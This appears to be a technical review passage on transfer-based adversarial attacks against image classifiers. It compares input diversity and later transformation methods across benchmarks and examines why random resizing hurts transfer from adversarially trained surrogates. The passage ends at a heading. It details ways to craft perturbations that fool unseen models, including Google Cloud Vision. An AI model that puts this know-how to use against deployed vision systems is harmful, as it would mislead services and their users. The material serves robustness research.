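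When Xie and colleagues raised p from 0 to 0.5 with Inception-v3 as the seventh network, success on the surrogates fell from 96.6% to 88.9%, while success on Inception-v3 rose from 43.7% to 69.9%. At p = 1, the attack never uses the untransformed image, even though the surrogates are tested on it. This doesn't matter to an attacker who cares only about an unfamiliar target, and Xie and colleagues suggest p = 1 for that case.

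They also ran the attack against entries from the 2017 competition, using p = 0.4 and eight surrogates. DI raised the momentum attack's average success over six targets from 66.4% to 73.0%. But three of those targets were among the eight surrogates. Over the other three, the average rose from 35.7% to 51.4%:

| Target | Momentum | Momentum with DI |
|---|---|---|
| Network that removes noise from the image | 14.9% | 20.0% |
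| Random resizing and padding | 45.7% | 69.8% |
| JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming | 46.6% | 64.4% |

The largest gain came on the target whose preprocessor uses nearly the same operations as DI. The attack was partly optimized against that target's own preprocessing, so the gain reflects both better transfer between models and better survival of the perturbation through preprocessing. The third target is a better test of unfamiliar preprocessing, since DI includes neither compression nor rotation.

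### How far the analogy with data augmentation goes

Developers often resize, crop or flip a classifier's training images at random. This data augmentation stops the classifier from relying on incidental details such as an object's exact position. Xie and colleagues reasoned that it should also stop a perturbation from overfitting the surrogate.

In an attack, however, images and networks swap roles. Training adjusts a network's weights on a sample of images so that the network gets new images right, whereas an attack adjusts a perturbation on a sample of networks, usually just one, so that it fools new networks. The direct counterpart of more training images would be more surrogate networks.

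Transformed images can partly substitute for extra surrogates. Feeding T(x) to the surrogate f is the same as feeding x to a combined network f(T(·)), so each random T yields a slightly different network. But all these networks share the same weights, and they may not differ from one another in the ways that real targets differ from the surrogate.

Xie and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison between random resizing and adding surrogate networks. Averaged over the three other standard surrogates, DI on a single network fooled Inception-v3 47.9% of the time, while plain iteration on six networks fooled it 43.7% of the time. For ResNet-152, the rates were 24.4% and 25.4%. Random resizing therefore helped about as much as five extra networks on these targets. On the adversarially trained Inception-v3, DI on one surrogate averaged 8.2%, and plain iteration on six networks reached 12.9%.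 Two of those six were adversarially trained, which evidently adds a kind of variation that resizing a standard network's input does not.

Xie and colleagues also hypothesize that networks trained on the same images may have similar decision boundaries, and that a perturbation robust to small transformations lies in a wider region of misclassified images, which other networks are more likely to share. They left testing this to later work.

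### How the later methods differ

Translation-invariant (TI) attacks seek a perturbation that still works when the image shifts by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for every shift would be slow, so the attacker blurs a single gradient to approximate the average over all shifts. This approximation assumes that the network responds the same way wherever the object is in the image, which would make the gradients shifted copies of one another.

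The scale-invariant method (SI) scales the image's brightness rather than its size. It multiplies all pixel values by factors such as 1/2 and 1/4 and averages the gradients over the resulting copies. Variance tuning (VT) averages gradients over copies with random noise added.

Admix adds a faint copy of a photograph from another category to the image. The attacker still computes the loss for the original label. Each step averages the gradient over several such mixtures.

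Some methods work on frequencies. The spectrum simulation method applies the cosine transform that JPEG uses, adds noise and randomly rescales the coefficients, then converts the result back into an image. Unlike JPEG, it does not round them, so the gradient is exact.

Block-wise methods cut the image into blocks. The structure-invariant attack (SIA) applies a separately chosen transformation to each block, while block shuffle and rotation (BSR) moves the blocks around and rotates them. Both change the image as a whole much more than DI does, but each block keeps its local detail.

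Other methods choose transformations automatically. The adaptive image transformation learner trains a network to predict the best combination for each image, and learn to transform (L2T) searches for a good combination at every step. Operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation (OPS) uses many transformations and random perturbations at once. These methods can take far more computation than a single fixed transformation.

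### DI at several sizes

The diversity-ensemble method (DEM) is closest to DI. Zou, Pan and colleagues (2021) designed it to work with TI's blurred gradients and introduced it in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs, Diversity-Ensemble and Region Fitting*. They noticed that gradients taken through resizing contain rows and columns of zeros, probably at pixels the interpolation skips. They say these stripes protect the gradient from losing information when TI blurs it.

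A modified version of DI transforms the image at every step, so it doesn't need the transformation probability p. It also allows backgrounds much larger than 330 pixels, and it shrinks the padded image back to 299×299 before passing it to the surrogate model. DEM does this with five backgrounds, from 340 to 500 pixels wide, and combines the five sets of logits into one loss.

Zou and colleagues computed perturbations on Inception-v3 and tested them on three adversarially trained networks and three competition defences. All the attacks used momentum and TI. Average success rates over the six targets were 41.8% with ordinary DI, 52.0% with one larger resizing per step, 41.3% with SI using five copies, and 63.9% with DEM. DEM also uses five copies, so the number of copies does not explain its lead over SI.

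Without TI's blur, more extreme resizing, with the background enlarged from 320 to 500 pixels, lowered success on other networks. With the blur, success rose at first and then fell slightly. A transformation that looks useful in one combination of methods may therefore be harmful in another.

### The equal-copies comparison

Averaging over several copies of the image makes the gradient less noisy, whatever the transformation. Zhao and colleagues object that papers on SI, VT and Admix tested the new method with several copies per step but DI with only one. In the 2025 revision of their benchmark, they used the same number of copies for every method.

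The number of copies can change which attack performs better. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, VT with 20 copies succeeded on 68.6% of images, compared with 65.4% for DI with one copy. DI with 20 copies succeeded on 76.5%.

Their full benchmark covers 23 attacks and 11 defences. It uses 5,000 ImageNet images that four convolutional networks all classified correctly, and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each transformation attack ran for 50 steps with five copies of the image per step, without momentum or any other borrowed technique. The table gives percentage success rates for adversarial images made on ResNet-50. PubDef is a network trained to resist perturbations from 24 public models.

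| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT | PubDef | Google Cloud Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative | 79.6 | 72.7 | 43.6 | 21.2 | 48.7 | 55 |
| DI | 99.0 | 99.1 | 69.8 | 36.9 | 85.5 | 65 |
| TI | 96.9 | 96.1 | 63.0 | 34.5 | 78.4 | 62 |
| SI | 93.8 | 85.6 | 61.8 | 29.5 | 70.9 | 66 |
| VT | 95.4 | 92.5 | 67.1 | 35.9 | 79.1 | 61 |
| Admix | 86.7 | 83.5 | 53.4 | 26.5 | 63.7 | 67 |

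DI, the oldest of the five transformation attacks, came first on every target except Google's commercial service. Some of its leads are small because success rates were already close to 100%. When Zhao and colleagues halved the perturbation budget to 8/255, DI's lead over VT grew from 3.6 to 14.9 percentage points on DenseNet-121 and from 6.6 to 19.9 on VGG-19.

The Google results are too imprecise to rank the five methods. Zhao and colleagues sent the service 100 images per attack and counted a success when its top label for the adversarial image differed from its top label for the original. The five methods had success rates between 61% and 67%, and the standard error for a rate of 65% on 100 images is nearly 5 points. Even DI's 10-point lead over plain iteration could be due to chance.

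Zhao and colleagues attribute DI's success to the variety it introduces. They measured how far each transformation moved the surrogate's score for its top label. DI moved it by 0.23, TI by 0.0017, SI by 0.00039 and VT by 0.000091, while Admix had a negative value, −0.035. DI ranks first and Admix last on this measure, as in most of the transfer tests, but the other three methods match those tests less well. DI's value is about 135 times TI's, yet TI transferred nearly as well, and VT beat SI on all four undefended networks despite its lower value. With only five methods compared, these results are weak support for the explanation.

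DI's perturbations were about as visible as the plain attack's when measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio (28.0 decibels versus 28.1), while momentum lowered the ratio to 24.9. But they were more conspicuous when measured by Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of a neural network's activations on two sets of images. DI raised that distance from 33.8 to 66.1.

#### Defences in the same benchmark

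Three of the defences transform the input. One reduces the number of colour levels, one replaces random pixels with their neighbours, and one resizes and pads at random. DI succeeded on 100% of images against all three, and plain iteration succeeded on 98.2% to 100%.

These figures are weak evidence about transfer. Plain iteration fooled other undefended networks only 21% to 80% of the time, so the network behind the three preprocessors was probably the surrogate. If so, the result shows whether perturbations survive an unexpected transformation on a network the attacker already has. Survival was high because the perturbations were large and the transformations mild. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier successes of such defences involved much smaller perturbations.

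DI did not help against networks with strong adversarial training. One such network misclassified 22.2% of the images without an attack, 22.1% under the plain iterative attack and 22.9% under DI. With DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image generator, the error rate was 8.3% on unattacked images, 16.1% under DI and 19.1% under VT.

Attacks that train a neural network to produce the perturbations did better than DI on most targets. One of them succeeded on 99.2% of images against Inception-v3 and on 94 of the 100 images sent to Google. Unlike DI, these attacks need extra data and training.

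### A review of more than a hundred attacks

Wang and colleagues ran nineteen transformation attacks in a single framework for their 2026 review. Each attack used momentum and ten steps on 1,000 images, with a budget of 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Their published averages cover the surrogate, seven other standard networks and five defences. The table adds an average, calculated from the same results, for only the seven other standard networks, four of which use transformer designs. All figures are percentages.

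| Attack | All thirteen | Seven other standard networks | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 38.3 | 34.3 | 14.5 |
| TI | 38.8 | 31.1 | 15.3 |
| SI | 47.9 | 48.5 | 24.5 |
| DI | 49.6 | 50.9 | 27.5 |
| Admix | 56.6 | 61.1 | 32.5 |
| DEM | 68.1 | 76.4 | 48.2 |
| Spectrum simulation | 68.7 | 75.6 | 50.7 |
| BSR | 74.0 | 84.5 | 54.3 |
| L2T | 76.4 | 85.5 | 63.2 |
| OPS | 91.2 | 96.5 | 90.6 |

Of the fifteen methods listed after DEM, seven have a lower average than DEM, seven have a higher one and one has the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that some papers left DEM out of their comparisons and so claimed progress that had not occurred. The choice of targets can also change which of two similar methods ranks higher. Spectrum simulation is slightly ahead of DEM over all thirteen columns but slightly behind it on the seven other standard networks.

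The later methods BSR, L2T and OPS still beat DEM by 6 to 23 points over all thirteen columns, and OPS nearly doubled DEM's success rate on ViT.

### Where the two benchmarks agree and clash

In both benchmarks, a newer method is often no better than an older one, and DI outperforms SI. Admix trails DI by 12.3 percentage points on DenseNet-121 in Zhao and colleagues' test but leads it by 7.0 points on average in Wang and colleagues'.

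The number of copies probably explains much of this. Wang and colleagues do not say that they gave every method the same number. They note that many recent attacks succeed because they use gradients from several copies, and they ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use. VT shows the same pattern. It averaged 52.7% to DI's 49.6% in their review, and VT with 20 copies also beat DI with one in Zhao and colleagues' example.

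DEM is a fairer comparison within the review because it is essentially DI with several copies. It beats Admix by 11.5 points and VT by 15.4. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' ranking, although DEM's larger resizing also contributes to its lead.

TI ranks second among the five methods in one benchmark and below DI, SI and Admix in the other. The two groups appear to have tested different versions of TI. Zhao and colleagues shifted the image at random by up to two pixels and averaged over five copies, whereas Wang and colleagues describe the shortcut of blurring a single gradient. Compared with momentum alone, the blur lowered success on most standard networks but raised it against DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3%.

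Studies also run the attack for different numbers of steps. Zhao and colleagues allowed 50 because they found that transformation attacks without momentum need more than 10, while momentum attacks converge within 10 and can get worse after that. Wang and colleagues' review ran DI for 10 steps with a single random copy at each, which gives the randomness little opportunity to average out. Methods that average several copies per step depend less on the number of steps.

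All these figures may depend on how the adversarial images were stored. Wang and colleagues point out that several studies test images held in memory as decimal numbers, although a real attacker has to save them in a file. They recommend saving the images as PNG or JPEG before testing. PNG only rounds the pixel values, but JPEG would add a preprocessing step that most of these attacks are not designed for.

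### Perspective changes and the strongest recent results

Tilting a photograph changes its geometry in ways that resizing and shifting cannot. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, use such changes inside the attack. Their method, PIA, moves the image's four corners at random by up to 30% of its width or height and warps the rest to fit. A point (u, v) moves to

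u′ = (h₁₁u + h₁₂v + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + 1)
v′ = (h₂₁u + h₂₂v + h₂₃) / (h₃₁u + h₃₂v + 1)

The four corners supply eight equations, enough to solve for the eight unknown values of h.

If all four corners of the image moved independently, simpler changes such as a plain shift would almost never occur. Liang and colleagues calculate that the corners would form a parallelogram about once in 70,000 draws. Their attack therefore moves the four corners freely in only 40% of cases, and restricts the result to a parallelogram in 30%, a rectangle in 20% and a shift of the whole image in 10%.

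PIA averages 20 copies per step and uses momentum, ten steps and a budget of 16/255. Liang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images, using four convolutional surrogates in turn against eight targets, of which four were convolutional and four were based on transformers. Their averages include the surrogate. The table gives results for ResNet-50 in per cent. The last two columns are calculated from their figures. SID combines resizing at several scales with local mixing of images, and PIA-Mix draws half its copies from PIA and half from SID.

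| Attack | All eight | Seven without the surrogate | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 60.0 | 54.3 | 27.9 |
| BSR | 77.1 | 73.8 | 55.4 |
| SID | 82.2 | 79.7 | 65.1 |
| PIA | 82.9 | 80.5 | 66.4 |
| PIA-Mix | 85.5 | 83.5 | 71.5 |
| L2T | 90.9 | 89.5 | 82.1 |
| OPS | 93.2 | 92.2 | 86.7 |

PIA leads SID by only 0.1 to 1.0 points, depending on the surrogate. Its lead over DI is much larger, but the other methods kept the settings from their original papers, so the comparison does not hold the number of copies equal. L2T and OPS remained well ahead but required more computation. Adding perspective changes to their pools of transformations raised L2T's average to 92.1% and OPS's to 94.2%.

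A test by Liang and colleagues suggests that more variety improves transfer only up to a point. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ConViT, a transformer, as the target, momentum alone succeeded on 13.7% of images. Adding warps that keep parallel lines parallel raised this to 41.3%, and adding perspective changes raised it to 49.3%. Two more flexible warps, which can bend straight lines, reached only 37.5% and 23.0%. Liang and colleagues suggest that such bending disturbs the direction of the gradient. Zou and colleagues' finding that larger resizing hurt DI when they left out the blur also suggests a limit to the benefit of variety.

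Success rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare, even for the same attack. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same budget, DI fooled Inception-v3 on 69.8% of images in Zhao and colleagues' tests, 57.1% in Wang and colleagues' and 76.1% in Liang and colleagues'. Against MobileNet-v2, Wang and colleagues measured 66.2% and Liang and colleagues 95.3%. The benchmarks used different image sizes, step sizes and images, and may also have used different weights. Wang and colleagues warn that newer public weights for ResNet were trained with stronger augmentation and are more robust, and with a robust surrogate DI can reduce transfer.

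OPS leads both recent comparisons, but only for untargeted attacks. In Wang and colleagues' targeted tests, which used 300 steps, L2T produced the chosen label on an average of 77.6% of images across the seven other standard networks, compared with 23.7% for OPS. Against four of the five defences, however, L2T succeeded on less than 3% of images and OPS on 36% to 49%.

Averages that include surrogates also make methods look more alike. When Liang and colleagues used all four convolutional networks together as surrogates, their published averages were 76.9% for DI and 93.2% for PIA. Half of the models in each average were these surrogates, on which both attacks scored 100%, except for DI's 99.6% on one network. On the four transformers, which neither attack had used, DI averaged 54.0% and PIA 86.4%.

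## Experiments that vary the surrogate: when input diversity reduces transfer

Benchmarks of input diversity (DI) and its successors mostly use standard networks as surrogates. An attacker can also use an adversarially trained surrogate, and images crafted on some of these transfer much better. But adding DI with such surrogates often lowers the success rate.

### Slightly robust surrogates

*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) compared ResNet-50 surrogates that received different amounts of adversarial training. The maximum Euclidean length of the training perturbations ranged from 0 for the standard network to 5 for the most robust one. The targeted attacks ran for 300 steps on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for three of the surrogates. CLIP is a transformer trained to match images with captions.

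| Target | Standard surrogate | Trained at length 0.1 | Trained at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

A little adversarial training of the surrogate helped against every target. Attack success on the convolutional networks peaked at a length of about 0.1, while the two transformers in the table were easier to fool with the surrogate trained at length 1. Training beyond the peak made the surrogate worse.

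Springer and colleagues think that slightly robust networks rely on features that many other networks share. To test this, they altered images until the surrogate's second-to-last layer responded as it did to a second image. They then compared the target's responses to the altered image and the second one. With ViT as the target, the average cosine similarity between these responses was 0.07 for the standard surrogate, 0.21 for surrogates trained on perturbations of length 0.25 and 0.5, and 0.09 for length 5. They suggest that a very robust network doesn't use many of the fragile features that standard targets use, so an attack on it doesn't change those features.

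Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the same rise and fall by two properties of the surrogate. One is smoothness, or how little the loss gradient changes when the image changes. They measure it by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which is smaller for smoother models. The other is gradient similarity, the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a small ImageNet subset, the stronger the adversarial training, the smoother the surrogate was, but the less similar its gradients were to those of standard targets. Transfer improves while the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity, then declines.

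In the same study, some common ways of augmenting a surrogate's training images, such as blending two images or masking part of one, also made transfer worse. Transforming images while training the surrogate can therefore have the opposite effect to transforming them during the attack, although DI uses different transformations.

Robust surrogates help most when the target is also robust. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) report in *RobustBlack* that robust surrogates raised success rates by an average of 6.49 percentage points across attacks and target models. With standard surrogates, the success rate of LGV, a strong transfer attack, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target was a network adversarially trained in 2020. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) describes slightly robust surrogates as an accepted way to make targeted attacks transfer.

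Springer and colleagues resized, cropped and flipped the image at random in every attack, so their results show how the surrogate affects transfer but not whether the random resizing helped.

### Switching input diversity on and off

Jiang and Chen tested this directly in their preprint of June 2026 by varying the surrogate and the transformation probability p while keeping the attack fixed. The attack used momentum and ten steps of 2/255, with a budget of 16/255. No model served as both surrogate and target. Their version of input diversity (DI) shrinks the image to a random size between 90% and 100% of its original width and pads it back to 224 pixels, whereas Xie and colleagues enlarged the image.

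The main comparison used two ResNet-50 surrogates, a standard one and one that Engstrom and colleagues had trained on perturbations of up to 4/255 per pixel. The table gives success rates, in per cent, over all 1,000 ImageNet images, without DI (p = 0) and with DI at every step (p = 1).

| Target | Standard surrogate, no DI | Standard surrogate, DI | Robust surrogate, no DI | Robust surrogate, DI |
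|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 51.9 | 66.5 | 86.0 | 80.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.9 | 49.2 | 82.3 | 75.5 |
| Swin-B | 40.9 | 54.1 | 68.6 | 55.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 50.7 |
| Average | 44.0 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 65.7 |

DI raised the success rate by an average of 14.6 percentage points with the standard surrogate and lowered it by 10.3 with the robust one. The success rates for the two surrogates move apart as p rises, which Jiang and Chen call the Scissors Effect. In a finer sweep of p on three surrogates, success either rose steadily or fell steadily, so the best setting was always 0 or 1.

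The loss occurred on all four targets, but its size varied. With the robust surrogate, it averaged 12.1 points, counting only images that each target classified correctly before the attack. Jiang and Chen estimated the uncertainty by resampling the four targets, which gave a 95% interval of 7.2 to 17.0 points.

Even with DI, the robust surrogate transferred better on average than the standard one, but this depends on the perturbation budget. At 4/255, DI raised the standard surrogate's success from 32.5% to 47.1% and lowered the robust one's from 34.9% to 32.0%. The standard surrogate with DI therefore did best at this budget, 12 points ahead of the robust surrogate without DI.

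Researchers also use transfer attacks to measure how well a defence works. If they use a robust surrogate and leave input diversity on, the attack is weaker than it could have been and the defence looks more effective than it is.

### How much adversarial training reverses the effect

To isolate the effect of the strength of adversarial training, Jiang and Chen used ResNet-50 networks that Salman and colleagues had trained by the same method with different perturbation limits. The table gives success rates, in per cent, on 500 images for two targets, and the change due to DI, in percentage points.

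| Training limit | Swin-B, no DI | Swin-B, DI | Change | ViT-B, no DI | ViT-B, DI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 41.2 | 54.2 | +13.0 | 34.4 | 50.4 | +16.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4 | 82.9 | −5.5 | 91.8 | 91.1 | −0.7 |
| 1/255 | 86.0 | 79.1 | −6.9 | 90.0 | 90.1 | +0.1 |
| 2/255 | 78.4 | 65.9 | −12.5 | 87.8 | 82.1 | −5.7 |
| 4/255 | 62.2 | 51.3 | −10.9 | 78.8 | 71.4 | −7.4 |
| 8/255 | 44.4 | 37.8 | −6.6 | 62.6 | 52.9 | −9.7 |

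Against Swin-B, DI reduced transfer even at the smallest training limit. Against ViT-B, its effect was smaller than the sampling error at 0.5/255 and 1/255, and became clear only at 2/255. The training limit at which DI switches from helping transfer to reducing it therefore depends on the target.

The choice of surrogate mattered more here than whether DI was used. Without DI, adversarial images made with the surrogate trained at 0.5/255 fooled Swin-B 88.4% of the time, 34.2 points more than images made with the standard surrogate and DI.

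The loss occurs with several surrogate architectures and training methods. Jiang and Chen tested five robust surrogates, covering four architectures and four training methods, against Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B. DI lowered success by 4.5 to 18.7 points in all nine pairs where the surrogate and target had different architectures. It also lowered success by 11.6 points when the surrogate was a robust ResNet-50 and the target a standard ResNet-50, so the loss can occur even when the architectures match.

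It is unclear whether Springer and colleagues would have achieved even higher success rates without random resizing. Jiang and Chen found that DI also hurt targeted attacks, cutting the robust surrogate's success from 5.2% to 3.6% on Inception-v3 and from 2.7% to 1.8% on Swin-B. But those rates are far below the ones Springer's team reached in 300 steps. Springer's surrogates were also trained against perturbations of limited Euclidean length, while Jiang and Chen restrict their claim to surrogates trained with a limit on the change to each pixel.

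### Ten attacks and two software libraries

Jiang and Chen also added DI to ten other attacks, including momentum, Admix, variance tuning, and block shuffle and rotation, with Swin-B as the target. On the robust surrogate, DI reduced the success of all ten, by 0.6 to 15.6 points. On the standard surrogate, it improved nine, by 0.2 to 1.9 points.

The losses in all ten attacks are weaker evidence than ten independent results would be, because the attacks share the same images and models and are often variations on one another. Jiang and Chen estimate that they carry about as much information as four or five independent attacks. Only four of the ten losses on Swin-B were clearly different from zero, compared with nine of ten when they repeated the test on ConvNeXt-B. They then pooled the ten attacks, counting only images that both surrogate and target classified correctly without an attack.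 The average loss with the robust surrogate was 3.9 points on Swin-B and 6.3 on ConvNeXt-B.

The panel also exposes a problem with the size of the effect. It used a software library called TransferAttack, while the main comparison used another called torchattacks. Both include what is nominally the same momentum attack from the robust ResNet-50 to Swin-B:

| Surrogate | Library | No DI | DI | Change |
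|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | torchattacks | 68.6% | 55.5% | −13.1 |
| Robust | TransferAttack | 42.2% | 40.5% | −1.7 |
| Standard | torchattacks | 40.9% | 54.1% | +13.2 |
| Standard | TransferAttack | 23.9% | 24.1% | +0.2 |

Jiang and Chen attribute the gap in success rates to different defaults for the number of steps, the step size and the preparation of the input. They advise comparing only the changes within each library. But these changes also differ between the libraries, by a factor of nearly eight with the robust surrogate, and the gain with the standard surrogate almost disappears in one of them. DI changes the success rate in the same direction in both libraries, but the drop of about ten points was found with only one implementation of the attack.

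Adding DI to the spectrum simulation method, which randomly rescales an image's frequencies, caused the largest loss in the panel, 15.6 points. Jiang and Chen thought this happened because the method makes the surrogate's gradient more consistent, leaving DI less noise to remove. They recorded this prediction before testing it, but all 24 of their measurements, covering eight methods on three surrogates, contradicted it. They leave the result unexplained.

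### Resizing and shifting separately

To separate the effects of DI's resizing and shifting, Jiang and Chen ran the attack with neither change, with each alone and with both. They needed a version of DI that enlarges the image, because in the shrinking version the position can vary only if the size does. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, over six pairs with a standard surrogate and twelve with a robust one.

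| Surrogates | Neither | Resizing only | Shifting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3 | 53.0 | 57.1 | 60.2 |
| Robust | 73.5 | 64.0 | 71.4 | 61.5 |

The effect of resizing is the average of two differences, one measured without shifting and one with it. For robust surrogates, resizing reduces transfer by 9.71 points and shifting by 2.32, so resizing causes most of the loss. For standard surrogates, resizing adds 4.38 points and shifting adds 8.47, about two thirds of the gain.

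These figures suggest that shifting alone is a compromise for an attacker who doesn't know how the surrogate was trained. It raises success by 9.8 points with a standard surrogate and lowers it by only 2.1 with a robust one. The translation-invariant (TI) method, which blurs the gradient to imitate shifting, is not a substitute, since in a separate test with the robust ResNet-50 as surrogate it lowered success on Swin-B from 67.6% to 49.2%.

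The amount by which DI reduces transfer from the robust surrogate also depends on the interpolation method. The average drop was 10.4 points with bilinear interpolation and 5.1 points with bicubic interpolation, which preserves more fine detail. Transfer from the standard surrogate rose by 13 to 15 points with either method. The smaller drop with bicubic interpolation fits the idea that smoothing damages the robust surrogate's gradient, since otherwise the drop would probably depend little on how much detail the interpolation keeps.

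### Less noise, but a different direction

Jiang and Chen propose that robust and standard networks respond differently because their gradients contain different amounts of noise. Averaging gradients over randomly transformed images cancels some of the noise, but resizing also changes the direction of the average. In a standard network, the benefit of reducing noise outweighs the harm from this change, whereas a robust network's gradients contain so little noise that the main effect is the harmful change of direction.

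Their measure of noise is local gradient consistency (LGC), the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image x and the gradients at K slightly altered copies:

LGC(x) = (1/K) · Σₖ cos(∇J(x, y), ∇J(x + ξₖ, y))

Here ξₖ is random noise of at most 1/255 per pixel, and K is 5. An LGC of 1 means the gradient's direction does not change. In one set of measurements on ImageNet, LGC averaged 0.64 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.98 for the robust one.

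A simple model then shows how the sign of DI's effect could reverse. It treats the surrogate's gradient as μ + η, where μ is a fixed signal and η is random noise with variance σ² in each of its n entries. It also assumes that μ points in the direction that fools the target. The signal-to-noise ratio is

ρ = ‖μ‖² / (nσ²)

DI replaces this gradient with an average of m transformed ones. A matrix R represents what resizing does to each, and three numbers describe the result:

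- c is the cosine of the angle between Rμ and μ, so c = 1 means that resizing leaves the signal's direction unchanged.
- g = ‖Rμ‖² / ‖μ‖² is the fraction of the signal's squared length that remains after resizing.
- κ = tr(RRᵀ) / (nm) is the fraction of the noise's expected squared length that remains after resizing and averaging. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The model scores an attack direction by its average component along μ, divided by its root-mean-square length. The scores are

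without DI: √(ρ / (1 + ρ))
with DI: c / √(1 + κ/(gρ))

Setting them equal and solving for ρ gives the crossover:

ρ* = (c² − κ/g) / (1 − c²)

If c is positive and κ/g < c² < 1, DI helps when ρ is below ρ* and hurts when ρ is above it. As the noise approaches zero, the score approaches 1 without DI and c with it, so DI lowers the score when the gradient has no noise.

Suppose c = 0.95 and κ/g = 0.05. Then

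ρ* = (0.9025 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.9025) ≈ 8.7

Jiang and Chen measured a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.0 for the standard ResNet-50 and 37.3 for the robust one, on opposite sides of this crossover. At these ratios, DI would raise the standard network's score from 0.71 to 0.93 and lower the robust network's from 0.99 to 0.95.

The example depends heavily on the assumed constants. κ is inversely proportional to m, the number of gradients averaged. If κ/g = 0.05 came from averaging ten transformed gradients, using only one would raise it to 0.5 and lower the crossover to about 4.1. DI uses one transformed gradient per step. Momentum then averages gradients over steps, but the formula does not include that.

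### Testing the account

When Jiang and Chen measured the constants on real networks, c was 0.39 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.52 for the robust one, far below the 0.95 in the example. With the measured values of κ/g, 0.122 and 0.063, the formula gives crossovers of about 0.03 and 0.28. Both networks have signal-to-noise ratios much higher than these crossovers, so DI should hurt both, but it raised the standard network's average success by 14.6 points.

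A more general version of the formula, which allows for a new random transformation each time, did no better. Jiang and Chen used it to make predictions for seven surrogates before attacking them. It predicted that DI would hurt all seven, but was right about only two. The five standard surrogates gained between 9.8 and 23.3 points. Jiang and Chen write that the formula had matched all eight surrogates they used to develop it, but with their published constants it also predicts a loss for the standard ResNet-50, which contradicts that claim.

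The formula may have failed partly because its constants were estimated from 20 transformed gradients at a time, while the attack uses one per step. But re-evaluating the formula for one gradient left only one of the seven surrogates with any crossover. The linear model also fits real gradients badly, with an error 1.04 to 1.28 times the length of the gradient it started from. The formula therefore shows how a reversal could arise under simple assumptions, but does not predict when one will occur.

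Direct measurements give the general idea more support. Jiang and Chen averaged 20 transformed gradients and divided the variance of the result by the noise in one ordinary gradient, so a ratio below 1 means that averaging reduced the noise. The ratio was 0.06 for the standard ResNet-50 and 1.38 for the robust one. It was below 1 for all six standard surrogates and above 1 for eight of the nine robust ones. Averaging also had a drawback of similar size in both groups, because it moved the gradient away from the original by 0.98 of the original's length for standard surrogates and 0.85 for robust ones.

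These ratios also depend on averaging 20 gradients. A single transformed gradient has 20 times the variance of that average, which makes the ratio for the standard ResNet-50 about 1.1. One step of DI therefore removes no noise even on that model, so any reduction must come from combining many steps. This is plausible, since Gao and colleagues found that iterative attacks average over random defences in this way, but the measurements don't test it.

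The ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 is the robust surrogate with a signal-to-noise ratio below 1. That ratio is only 0.4 and its variance ratio is 0.03, so it resembles a standard network and DI should help it. Instead, DI lowered its transfer success by 6.6 points against Swin-B and 9.7 against ViT-B. Jiang and Chen suspect that ResNet-50 is too small for such strong training, which reduced its accuracy on unattacked images from 76.1% to 54.5%. That might explain why its gradient is noisy, but it doesn't explain why removing the noise makes the attack worse.

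They also checked whether DI turns the surrogate's gradient towards the target's. On unattacked images, it did so slightly for all three pairs with a standard surrogate. With a robust surrogate, it turned the gradient away in eight of nine pairs, but the change was clearly different from zero in only two. This initial change also didn't identify the images on which DI made the attack fail. Measurements taken at every step of the attack did better, but the best of them typically explained only about 12% of the variation between images.

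### Smaller images and robust targets

The effect is weaker on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32×32 pixels. At p = 0.5, DI raised success by 2.1 to 3.9 points with four standard surrogates and lowered it by 3.6 and 4.3 points with two robust ones. At p = 1, the losses with the robust surrogates grew to 7.1 and 8.4 points, and the gain with the one standard surrogate tested at that setting fell to 0.5 points. Apparently, too much transformation can weaken attacks made with standard surrogates too.

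The effect nearly vanished on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, which Jiang and Chen had named in advance as a test of how widely their finding applies. The change due to DI ranged from −0.10 to +1.45 points across one standard and six robust surrogates, and the largest gain came with a robust surrogate.

Image size may be part of the reason, but the targets also differed, since every CIFAR-100 target was robust and the main ImageNet targets were standard. On CIFAR-10, where the image size stayed the same, DI lowered one robust surrogate's transfer by 6.8 points against a standard VGG-16 and raised it by 0.1 against a robust target. DI's gains can also be smaller against robust targets. On ImageNet, it added 13.0 points when the standard ResNet-50 attacked Swin-B, but only 1.1 and 1.3 against robust ResNet-50 networks.

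The advice to switch DI off when testing defences has limited scope, because the clearest losses in transfer occurred with a robust surrogate and a standard target. Evaluations of adversarially trained defences pair robust surrogates with robust targets, as Djilani and colleagues did. The CIFAR results suggest that DI may make little difference for those pairs.

### Deciding from the surrogate's gradient

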